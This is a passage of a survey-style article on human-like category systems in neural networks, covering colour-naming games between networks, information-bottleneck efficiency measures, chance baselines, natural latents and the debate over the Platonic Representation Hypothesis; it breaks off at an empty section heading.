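# Human-like category systems in neural networks and communicating artificial agents

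## Category systems, naming games and how a match with humans is measured

A category system divides some domain, such as colours, relatives, numbers or household objects, into groups, usually with one group for each word. Every human language has many category systems, which linguists and anthropologists have long compared across languages. More recently, researchers have started to study the category systems of artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable weights. Some of these networks learn from text or pictures that people made. Others start with no language and invent words while playing a game together. Their categories sometimes look a lot like human ones and sometimes hardly at all, and it is not obvious what we can conclude from a resemblance.

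Neural networks are useful for studying category systems because researchers can rerun their whole history under different conditions, which is impossible with a speech community. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) compares them to animal models in biology. Before asking why a network's categories match human ones, researchers have to establish that they do match, which is easy to get wrong. Most of the tools for measuring the match come from research on colour, where the human data are richest.

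### Colour words across languages

*Comparing Distributions of Color Words* opens with the example of Italian, which has two main words for blue, *azzurro* and *blu*, where English has one. Many other languages use a single word for both green and blue. This variation has a pattern. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages and proposed that all of them draw on the same eleven basic colour categories, and that languages add colour words in a roughly fixed order: first words for dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. Critics pointed out that 17 of the 20 were written languages of industrialized societies, that Berlin and Kay had tested only one speaker for most of the languages, and that all the speakers also knew English.

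In reply, fieldworkers for the World Color Survey (WCS) collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers in each of 110 unwritten languages, as Kay and Cook report in *World Color Survey*. Every speaker named the same 330 colour chips: 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as the manufacturer could make it, plus ten neutral chips from black to white.

Testing whether the languages agree more than chance would allow requires a measure of the distance between colours. CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates the difference people see. The grid of chips is unsuitable because a step to the next column can be a large visible change in one place and a small one in another. One axis of CIELAB is lightness. In the plane perpendicular to it, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. Kay and Regier (2003),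 in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, placed every WCS colour word at its average position in this space, found the nearest word in each of the other languages, and added up the distances. They then made 1,000 artificial versions of the survey by rotating each language's words around the hue circle by a random angle, which keeps the arrangement of words within a language but destroys any agreement between languages. The real total was lower than all 1,000 artificial ones, so colour words from different languages cluster more than chance would allow.

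Across human languages, the centres of colour categories fall in similar regions of colour space, but the number of colour words and the exact borders between categories vary a good deal. Most languages in the World Color Survey (WCS) have one term for both green and blue, and almost all of them include pink in red and orange in yellow. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has category borders where English has none. A network's colour naming could therefore be human-like without resembling English.

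### A naming game between two networks

Networks that invent words usually do so in a referential game, in which a speaker sees a target and sends a word, and a listener must pick the target from several candidates. The philosopher David Lewis described the ancestor of such games in 1969. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) describes a round played by neural networks. Applied to colour, the round goes as follows.

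1. The speaker network receives the target colour as a list of numbers, for instance its three CIELAB coordinates.
2. It computes a probability for each word in a fixed vocabulary and draws one word. The words are bare symbols (word 17, word 803) that mean nothing at the outset.
3. The listener network receives the word along with the candidates, which are the target and one or more distractors, and computes a probability for each candidate.
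4. If the listener picks the target, both networks earn a reward, and the training procedure adjusts their weights to make that outcome more likely next time.

In a common variant, which Galke and Raviv (2024) also describe in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, the listener sees no candidates and must reconstruct the target from the message alone. In both versions, the messages are random at first, and the pair develops a working code after enough rounds (about six million on average in the colour game of Chaabouni and colleagues). A researcher can then show the speaker all 330 chips, sample its word for each one repeatedly, and obtain a table in the same form as the WCS table for a human language.

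Step 2 poses a technical problem, and the way around it matters for the comparison with people. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This requires the error to vary smoothly with the weights. The error does not vary smoothly when the speaker draws a single word, because a tiny change in the speaker's probabilities almost always leaves the drawn word the same. The listener can still learn by backpropagation, but no error signal passes back through the word to the speaker.

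One fix, a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE, keeps the word discrete and uses the outcome of the round as a reward. If the pair did better than its recent average, the algorithm raises the probability of the word the speaker drew for that target; if it did worse, the algorithm lowers it. This works, but the updates are noisy (a word can get credit for the listener's lucky guess), and training fails more often.

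The other fix, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the word by a blend of words during training. The algorithm adds a random number g to the logarithm of each word's probability p, divides by a setting τ called the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

y = softmax((g + log p) / τ)

The weight falls almost entirely on one word at low temperatures and spreads over many at high temperatures. Because the blend varies smoothly with the speaker's parameters, backpropagation can run through both networks. After training, the speaker goes back to sending single words. But a blend can carry more information than any one word, so at high temperatures the two networks develop their code over a channel with more capacity than the one they use afterward.

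### Complexity, accuracy and the limit curve

Success in the game is a poor basis for comparing a network's code with a human vocabulary, since human languages did not develop through that game. The usual measure comes from the Information Bottleneck (IB), an information-theoretic method that gives the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applied it to colour words.

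Their model has three variables. U is the actual colour in the world. M is the meaning the speaker has in mind, which for each chip is a bell-shaped probability distribution in CIELAB, centred on the chip and wide enough to include its near neighbours. W is the word. A naming system is a rule q(w|m), the probability of using word w when the meaning is m. Because the rule uses probabilities, it can represent the disagreement people often have about borderline colours. The model also needs p(m), the communicative need, which is how often people need to talk about each colour.

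Complexity is the information, in bits, that the speaker's words carry about the speaker's meanings:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [ q(w|m) / q(w) ]

where the sum runs over all meanings and words, and q(w) is how often word w occurs overall. One word for everything gives zero. Many sharply bounded words give a large number.

Accuracy, I(W;U), is the information that words carry about things in the world. Its calculation assumes a Bayesian listener, who interprets each word exactly as the speaker's usage and the communicative need imply. On hearing *blue*, this listener averages the clouds of all the chips the speaker might call blue, weighted by how likely each chip is. Zaslavsky and colleagues show that accuracy equals a fixed amount, I(M;U), minus the average mismatch between the speaker's cloud and the listener's. The mismatch is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard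 measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Raising accuracy is therefore equivalent to reducing this mismatch.

An optimal system minimizes

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. A word depends on the world only by way of the speaker's meaning, so it can never carry more about the world than about the meaning. Up to β = 1, therefore, extra words don't pay for themselves, and the best system is a single word for all colours. As β rises above 1 new categories split off, and at very high values each of the 330 chips has its own word. Plotting the accuracy of the optimal systems against their complexity gives the limit curve. No system can lie above it. A system close to it is efficient, and the distance by which it falls short is its efficiency loss.

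The theory doesn't predict where on the curve a language will fall, because it takes β as given. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that a language with one colour word and a language with 330 would both be perfectly efficient, yet neither exists. Zaslavsky and colleagues had to fit β to each human language, and the values average about 1.03, in the steep early stretch of the curve where an extra bit of complexity adds the most accuracy. Human languages thus lie near the curve and also cluster in a short, low-complexity stretch of it, and the clustering is a separate finding that needs its own explanation.

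### Eight items and a few ways to name them

A small example shows what these quantities do and don't measure. It has eight items in a row, numbered 1 to 8 and equally likely to come up, and three words that cover four, two and two items. We assume for now that the speaker knows exactly which item is meant.

The speaker uses the big word half the time and each of the two small words a quarter of the time. The big word carries 1 bit and each small word carries 2, so the average, which is the complexity, is 1.5 bits. Identifying one item out of eight takes 3 bits, so on average 1.5 bits stay unresolved, because the listener still has four items to choose from after the big word and two after a small word.

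The calculation does not take into account which items share a word. The system {1–4}, {5,6}, {7,8} has 1.5 bits of complexity and 1.5 bits of accuracy, and so does the scrambled system {1,3,5,7}, {2,4}, {6,8}. When meanings are perfectly sharp, every consistent naming system has accuracy equal to complexity and therefore lies on the limit, so a test of efficiency cannot distinguish between them.

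Colour is different because the accuracy term takes similarity into account. The eight-item example can do the same if items 1 and 2 look alike, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. A speaker who sees item 1 then puts three quarters of the belief on item 1 and one quarter on item 2, and likewise within each pair. The table gives the complexity and accuracy of six systems, along with their distance from the system in the top row by a measure called NID, which the next paragraphs explain. In the fourth and fifth rows, the items form a ring, as hues do, with item 8 next to item 1.

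| System | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy, sharp meanings | Accuracy, blurred meanings | NID from the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1–4} {5,6} {7,8} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| {1,3,5,7} {2,4} {6,8} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| a word for each item | 3 | 3 | 2.19 | 0.50 |
| top row shifted by one: {2–5} {6,7} {8,1} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| top row shifted by two: {3–6} {7,8} {1,2} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
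| one word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When meanings are blurred, the scrambled system loses more than half its accuracy because its words separate items that look alike. Scattered categories in colour space lose accuracy for the same reason. But the system shifted by two is still exactly as efficient as the original while dividing the items differently, so even when similarity counts, two equally efficient systems need not be the same.

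### Measuring likeness, and what chance would give

The Normalized Information Distance (NID) compares two category systems directly and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). For two systems with words W₁ and W₂,

NID = 1 − I(W₁;W₂) / max{H(W₁), H(W₂)}

where I(W₁;W₂) is how many bits one system's word for an item reveals about the other system's word for it, and H is the entropy, the average information in a system's words. The tidy and scrambled systems above each have an entropy of 1.5 bits and share 0.5, so their NID is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, turn the scale around and report 1 − NID as "alignment", which is worth remembering when reading scores from different papers. NID applies to hard groupings, so researchers first assign each chip to its most frequent name. Zaslavsky and colleagues also devised a version, gNID,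 that works on the full probabilities.

Two random groupings of eight items into sets of four, two and two have an average NID of about 0.65, so two such systems that score 0.67 have no more in common than chance would produce. Chance rarely gives a score of 1, the value for systems that share no information, and the average chance score depends on the number and size of the categories. A system with a separate word for each item groups nothing, yet it scores 0.50 against a grouping into four, two and two, a better score than random groupings average.

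A random grouping is also a weak baseline. If the random categories must be unbroken stretches of the ring, in the same 4–2–2 pattern but starting anywhere, the average NID drops from 0.65 to 0.44. In colour, the 96 languages in the main comparison of Zaslavsky and colleagues average an NID of 0.31 from their corresponding optimal systems. The same researchers built 1,800 artificial systems from randomly placed, randomly shaped blobs in CIELAB, and these averaged 0.44 (the match with the earlier 0.44 is a coincidence). The languages do better, but by much less than a comparison with 1 would suggest. The result also depends on the estimate of communicative need. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred need from the naming data and checked the fit on languages they had left out of the estimate. When they instead assumed that all chips are equally needed, the average NID rose to 0.56.

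The rotation test provides a tougher baseline. It shifts a colour system along the hue dimension to see whether the system becomes less efficient or less like human systems. Only the position of the categories changes, while their number, size and shape stay roughly the same. The test goes back to *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (Regier, Kay and Khetarpal, 2007) and closely resembles the random rotations in Kay and Regier's study.

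Zaslavsky and colleagues compared each language with rotated versions of itself because a comparison with random naming would have shown little. Random systems carry almost no information and fall near the plot's origin. The colour grid has 40 hue columns, so each language has 39 rotated variants. The real system was more efficient than all of its variants for 93% of languages, and more efficient than most of them for the rest. The estimate of need came from the unrotated languages, which could have favoured them, but when all chips were given equal need the real system was the most efficient for 98% of languages.

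In the table, shifting the tidy system by one place cut the accuracy to 0.89, because the borders then ran through pairs that look alike, while shifting it by two left the accuracy unchanged. Position matters because the WCS chips form an irregular solid in CIELAB, with a prominent bulge at yellow, and the rotation test detects whether a system's borders suit those irregularities. In an even colour space, every rotation would do equally well and the test would be uninformative. It is also nearly uninformative for a vocabulary that only separates dark from light, since rotating the hues leaves such a system almost unchanged.

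In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu and colleagues (2013) had volunteers learn invented colour words and pass them along chains of learners. The resulting systems became more like those in the WCS. Because merely giving neighbouring colours the same name brings a random system closer to the WCS, the researchers applied the rotation test to the final systems. If that grouping alone explained the match, rotation should make no difference, but the unrotated systems matched the WCS significantly better than the fully rotated ones.

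Convexity is the loosest of the common measures. A category is convex if everything lying between two of its members also belongs to it. {5,6} is convex, but {2,4} isn't, because it skips 3. Chaabouni and colleagues count convexity among the features that human and network colour categories share. This result again has to be compared with chance. Of the 210 ways to split eight items in a row into sets of four, two and two, only three make every set convex, so the tidy system's convexity is unlikely to be luck. But eight one-item sets are always convex, and so is any system made by picking a few points in CIELAB at random and naming each colour after the nearest point. Kay and Regier note that even researchers who regard colour categories as largely arbitrary accept that no word covers unconnected regions of colour space. Convex categories show that a network groups similar items together,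 while NID and rotation test whether its borders fall where people put theirs.

### Four explanations for a match

If a network's categories pass all these tests, at least four things could explain the match, and they can operate together. The structure of the world, or of the senses (as in CIELAB's uneven shape), may favour certain groupings, so that any competent learner finds them. The need to communicate with few words may lead people and networks to the same economical systems. The learner's own biases may make some categories easier to acquire than others. This effect can build up through iterated learning, where each learner trains on a sample of the previous learner's output. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) combines iterated learning with communication. Finally, the match may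 come from human data and design choices, as Galke and Raviv think it does in most reports of similarity between people and large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text.

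## The case that categories follow the structure of the world

One explanation for the match between human and artificial categories is that the categories exist in the world and any good learner finds them. Dogs share many traits, from their anatomy to the noises they make, and very few animals are halfway between a dog and a cat. Treating dogs as one kind therefore helps a learner predict what the next dog will do, whether the learner is a child or a network, and whether or not anybody has taught it the word. Plato compared dividing the world this way to carving nature at its joints. In the strongest version of the view, the divisions don't depend on the learner, so any capable learner that must predict the world ends up with roughly the same categories.

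The best-known modern version of this view comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He describes abstraction as keeping whatever information about a part of the world is relevant far away from it, and dropping the rest. The summary is usually small. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but a few numbers, such as the temperature, capture nearly everything about them that matters across the room. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones.

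Wentworth has since worked on the mathematics with David Lorell. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) begins with everyday evidence. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is too few to single out a meaning from scratch, so most of the narrowing down must happen before the baby hears the word. Researchers also find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge separately trained networks with some success. But as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out long ago, two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world and have completely different internal structures. Predicting well is therefore not enough to make two learners share concepts, and the theory has to name a further condition that is.

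### Two conditions on a shared concept

A latent is a variable that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a cough. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever one part reveals about the other, it reveals by way of Λ.
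- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In bits, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁.

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, with a small error in bits on each. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close, because it can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and chunks far apart have nothing else in common. An Alignment Forum post, also called *Natural Latents*, applies the idea to categories. On this account, a summary of the general properties of dogs, without the details of any particular dog, would be a natural latent between individual dogs.

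A biased coin shows how the conditions work. Carol starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, then flips the coin 1,000 times and another 1,000 times. Suppose the first batch has 700 heads. She should now expect about 700 in the second, so the batches are far from independent. But if she learns that the bias is exactly 0.7, the first batch no longer helps her predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because each batch gives only an estimate of the bias. For a coin like this one, the two estimates are within 0.04 of each other about 19 times in 20. The bias is therefore only an approximate natural latent.

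Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder quantity, the side that comes up more often. The two batches nearly always agree on it unless the coin is close to fair. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first batch's majority side. The majority side is therefore nearly redundant, but it doesn't mediate between the batches. If Carol knows only that the coin favours heads, she will still expect more heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first than after seeing 550.

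They first prove that any latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that is redundant across them. Both parts carry the redundant information, and everything the parts share must pass through the mediator, so the mediator contains that information too. For Carol's coin, knowing the bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

### When two agents' concepts must agree

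The main theorem assumes that two observers, Alice and Bob, divide the same stretch of the world into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and each have a latent that mediates between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the first theorem, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. The "only if" half holds because X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate between the two parts, so Bob could use either as his latent. If Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, then Alice's must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers have natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two concepts are the same up to relabelling.

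The theorems depend on strong assumptions. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts always agree on some quantity that accounts for all the dependence between them. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they also assume that both agents make the same predictions, which a person and a network rarely do about anything complicated. Nor do the theorems guarantee that Bob has a concept of bias, since his latent could be the complete record of Carol's flips, which determines the bias. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that he would have one. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, so it suits a system with limited bandwidth. It is also the largest that is redundant, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They offer these as intuitions, not theorems, and they don't test any trained network.

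Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, care about this because people state their goals in their own concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that to act on human values, a system needs internal counterparts of the concepts those values refer to, and its own goals have to connect to those counterparts. A model of what people mean by "harm" is not enough if the system's goals refer to something else. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a capable system will already have most of the concepts it needs. If it is wrong, a person and a system could both find an instruction clear and still take it to refer to different things.

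### Do networks converge?

The usual evidence from trained networks comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, and the network treats inputs with similar lists as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues hypothesise that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different senses, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They argue that this happens because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are better able to reach the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

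Their main measurement uses 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. A vision model processes the images, and a language model processes the captions. For each image, the researchers find the ten other images with the closest representations, do the same for its caption, and count how many of the ten neighbours match. The average share of matching neighbours is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. They compute it for every pairing of layers from the two models and keep the highest value.

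The overlap rises as language models get better at predicting text and as vision models improve. It peaks at 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining 0.84 is noise or a real difference. The measurement compares networks with each other, not with people.

### Colour from co-occurrence

People do enter into their colour experiment. It starts from a result about an idealised world in which every kind of observation, whether pixels or words, is a one-to-one record of the same underlying events. A contrastive learner, which trains by telling pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs, settles there on a representation f in which

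f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is high when two things occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. A one-to-one record of the world preserves these probabilities, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only text learn the same similarities.

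To test this on colour, Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other. They converted the PMI values into dissimilarities and found the three-dimensional arrangement of colours that best fits them. For text, they put each of 20 English colour words into three sentences, such as "This color is [word]", and used the distances between the sentences' representations in two language models. Both methods roughly reproduced the perceptual layout of CIELAB.

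This is the most direct support for the view in the domain of colour, because the pixel counts involve no colour words. But Huh and colleagues present the match as side-by-side pictures, after rotating, scaling and flipping each layout to bring it as close as possible to CIELAB, and the comparison covers only 20 words. The text half also depends on sentences written by people with human eyes. And the result arranges colours without dividing them into categories.

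### How much of the agreement survives

The criticism of 2026 is mostly about measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two common practices inflate similarity scores. One involves centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares all the pairwise similarities in two representations at once. CKA is above zero even for unrelated random data, and it rises with the number of dimensions, so width alone makes networks look more alike. The other is reporting only the score for the most similar pair of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, so their best score tends to be higher by chance.

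Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, repeat the whole procedure hundreds of times (including the choice of the best layers), and move the zero of the scale up to the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. The original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis was neighbour overlap, and Huh and colleagues had reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

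Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the neighbour overlap itself. With only 1,024 items, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very near, and two models can agree because the collection contains no closer matches. In a large collection, a vision model matches an image of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collection grew.

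When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. So the two kinds of model share broad groupings but arrange the members of each group differently. Huh and colleagues had expected the information shared by images and captions to limit agreement, and found that fuller captions raised it. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. The rise in agreement with language-model ability also flattened for recent models when Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning tests, though it partly continued with the older tests that Huh and colleagues had used. They kept the vision side fixed, so the flattening is not conclusive.

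*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence reaches beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, the paper links all the items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also rises with model size after calibration. When the paper required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, most of the score disappeared, and about 5.5% was left at a middling level of strictness.

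The latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), disputes all three critiques. You and colleagues' global measure is mostly a local one, because the trees it compares always link each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared ones on the pairs Shi and colleagues studied. The fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from using a finer test, since an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. The calibration can erase a real trend, because the chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer and the method subtracts the chance level of a maximum over layers. In one family of language models, this turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When the layer was fixed in advance, either halfway up the network or at the end, the trend kept its sign. Shi and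 colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, though all of these studies find coarse agreement about neighbours.

### Sharing a representation and drawing the same borders

Two agents could represent the world identically and still categorise it differently. Suppose Alice and Bob both track the bias of every coin they see, as the theorem implies they would. Alice calls a coin "loaded" if its bias is at least 0.55, and Bob if it is at least 0.6. They share the same latent variable, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

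The CIELAB colour space is meant to fit speakers of English and of Berinmo alike, though the two languages divide colours differently. English has no word for the distinction that a Berinmo border marks, but an English speaker can see it and could learn to use it, so the concept translates well enough. A representation that recovered CIELAB perfectly would be equally compatible with both languages.

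Shi and colleagues prove, for an idealised learner, that two training objectives applied to the same world can produce representations that rank all distances in the same order but differ in the sizes of those distances. If two learners, one trained on each objective, started a new category wherever neighbouring items lay more than a fixed distance apart, they would draw different borders.

How freely category borders can vary presumably depends on the domain. Where things fall into separate clusters, as dogs and cats do, a border can move within the gap between them without changing how anything is classified. Hue has no such gaps. The irregular shape of colour space favours some borders over others, but evidently not strongly enough to give every language the same ones.

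### What the view predicts

If categories follow the structure of the world, networks with different architectures and training sets should learn the same categories, provided the training sets describe the same world. The categories should also change if the world does. For example, if a network is trained on photographs in which every hue has shifted a third of the way around the colour circle, its colour borders should shift too. If they stayed in place, that would be evidence that they come from the learner's own biases.

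Agreement between networks is the weaker test of whether categories follow the structure of the world, because the training sets are less independent than they look. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and Huh and colleagues concede that researchers may also be steering their systems toward human-like representations. The most informative cases are networks that got no category words from people, such as vision models that group objects without labels. Networks that develop colour borders while learning to recognise objects come close to this, though they learn from human object labels.

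The view is also hard to refute. Huh and colleagues suggest restricting the hypothesis to inputs with enough information and networks with enough capacity, so any failure to converge could be explained by too small a network or too little information in its data. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how large a network and how rich a data set they consider sufficient, and for which categories.

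## The case that categories come from the need to communicate with few words

If hue has no natural gaps, the world alone cannot determine how many colour words a language should have or where each one stops, but the need to communicate might. Speakers need words that distinguish the things a listener has to choose between. However, speakers and listeners have to learn every extra word and agree on what it covers. On this view, a vocabulary is a compromise between making useful distinctions and keeping the number of words small.

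The strongest version of this view is that any agents, whatever their biology, will arrive at an efficient category system if they have to tell things apart and can send only discrete signals. A signal is discrete if nothing lies between it and the next one. Words are discrete because there is no word halfway between *cat* and *dog* that names an animal halfway between them, whereas a whistle can slide through every pitch between two notes.

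The argument also explains why a word should cover things that resemble each other. Suppose the two candidates in a referential game always look clearly different. A word for a compact patch of similar colours then never causes a mistake, because the listener never has to choose between two colours in the patch, but a word for several scattered patches causes mistakes when the target comes from one patch and the distractor from another. Compact categories therefore improve communication even if nobody rewards compactness directly.

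### Noise and the size of a vocabulary

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, tested the idea with two small networks, each with a single layer of 20 hidden units. The speaker receives the CIELAB coordinates of one of the 330 WCS chips and has up to 50 words. The listener sees no candidates and guesses a chip from the whole set. The reward for a guess at a CIELAB distance d from the target is

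r = exp(−0.001 d²)

A correct guess earns 1, a guess 26 units away earns about half, and a guess 50 units away earns 0.08. Near misses still earn a lot, so the pair does well if each word covers similar colours.

Noise limits the size of the vocabulary; the reward does not favour a small one. Before the speaker sees a colour chip, the researchers add random error to its coordinates, much as a real tree's colour changes over the year, making a very exact colour word useless for finding it. They tried ten levels of noise, with variances doubling from 1 to 512, and trained 25 pairs of networks at each. The noisier the colours, the fewer words the pairs used. Adding noise to the message also shrank the vocabulary, though most of that effect came from the first small amounts.

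Kågebäck and colleagues then grouped the systems by number of words, from 3 to 11, and compared each group with the WCS languages of the same size. They measured communication cost, the number of bits the listener still lacks after hearing the word (1.5 in the earlier example with eight items and three words). The networks' costs closely followed those of the human languages and were well below those of random divisions, a weak baseline. They left the tougher comparison, with rotated versions of real languages, to later work.

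The match was worst for small vocabularies. Languages with few colour words separate light from dark, but the networks with few words did not, probably because of the noise. A variance of 512 means a standard deviation of about 22.6 units in every direction of colour space. The chips vary by 23.3 units in lightness but by 29.0 and 32.9 in the other two directions, so heavy noise hides the difference between light and dark first. Kågebäck and colleagues concluded that something besides noise probably affects how many colour words a language has.

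### A game with success as the only reward

Chaabouni and colleagues dropped the graded reward. In their game, the listener chooses between the target and one distractor, and the only training signal is whether it chose correctly. The speaker, a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, can use 1,024 words, enough for three different words per chip.

To imitate communities with different needs, Chaabouni and colleagues set a minimum CIELAB distance between target and distractor. They defined it as a percentile of the distances between all pairs of chips, so at the 50th percentile the distractor is at least the median distance from the target. A low percentile represents a society whose members often have to distinguish goods by shade, and a high one represents a society that needs only coarse distinctions. The networks failed to learn the game below the 20th percentile, and above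 the 80th some chips had no distractor far enough away.

Of 140 runs (seven settings between these limits, with 20 random starts each), 60 reached the 95% success that Chaabouni and colleagues required for inclusion. The systems from these runs had between 0.84 and 2.8 bits of complexity, compared with about 8.4 bits for a system with a separate word for each chip. All lay near the IB limit, at distances within the range of human languages. Like the human systems, they occupied only the lower part of the curve, where β (the value of a bit of accuracy in bits of complexity) lies between 1 and 1.14.

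Harder games led to more complex systems (p = 0.004 for the overall trend), but the trend was gradual, and no two settings differed significantly. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that differences in need could explain some of the variation among languages but not why the range is so narrow.

The 95% cutoff deserves some attention, because it affects which systems get counted. Suppose a speaker uses k equally common words and the distractor can be any chip. Target and distractor share a word about once in k rounds, and the listener then guesses correctly half the time, so the success rate is about

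1 − 1/(2k)

This gives 75% for two words and 95% for ten. Fewer words are needed when distractors are kept at a distance, because similar colours can then share a word without confusion. Even so, the cutoff will tend to remove the simplest systems. It sets a minimum complexity for the rest but, more surprisingly, no maximum.

The cutoff also doesn't obviously explain why none of the 60 systems had just two words. No language in the WCS has just two either. Chaabouni and colleagues changed the game so that two words were enough for a perfect score, but the networks still used at least three, and the researchers have no explanation for this. If the need to communicate with few words were the only cause, a game that two words can solve should sometimes produce two-word systems.

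### Stopping short of a perfect score

The ceiling may exist because the game is easy and more words would not have helped the networks. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by building alternative vocabularies with fuzzy c-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters and lets a point belong partly to several. They treated each cluster as a word, gave the vocabulary to a speaker and a Bayesian listener, and raised the number of clusters until the pair never failed. The table compares the simplest vocabulary that never failed with the most successful pair of networks at each setting.

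| Minimum distance (percentile) | Success of the best networks | Their complexity (bits) | Simplest perfect clustering system (bits) | Extra bits for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.5% | 2.50 | 5.39 | 2.89 |
| 30 | 97.0% | 2.28 | 4.34 | 2.06 |
| 40 | 95.8% | 2.23 | 4.01 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 98.8% | 2.68 | 3.75 | 1.07 |
| 60 | 97.0% | 2.17 | 3.44 | 1.27 |
| 70 | 97.6% | 2.30 | 3.39 | 1.09 |
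| 80 | 98.8% | 2.24 | 3.12 | 0.88 |

The networks never reached a perfect score, although a more complex vocabulary would have achieved one. So their vocabularies can't have stayed simple just because the networks had already solved the game.

But the unclaimed reward is small and requires relatively many extra bits. At the 50th percentile, the last 1.2 points of success require another 1.07 bits, and at the 20th percentile the last 4.5 points require another 2.89 bits. The clustering systems also had a listener that interprets every word perfectly without any training, so the comparison proves that better codes exist, but not that two networks could find them by trial and error. And fuzzy c-means doesn't search for the simplest perfect code, so perfect success may require fewer bits than the table suggests.

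### Making the channel continuous

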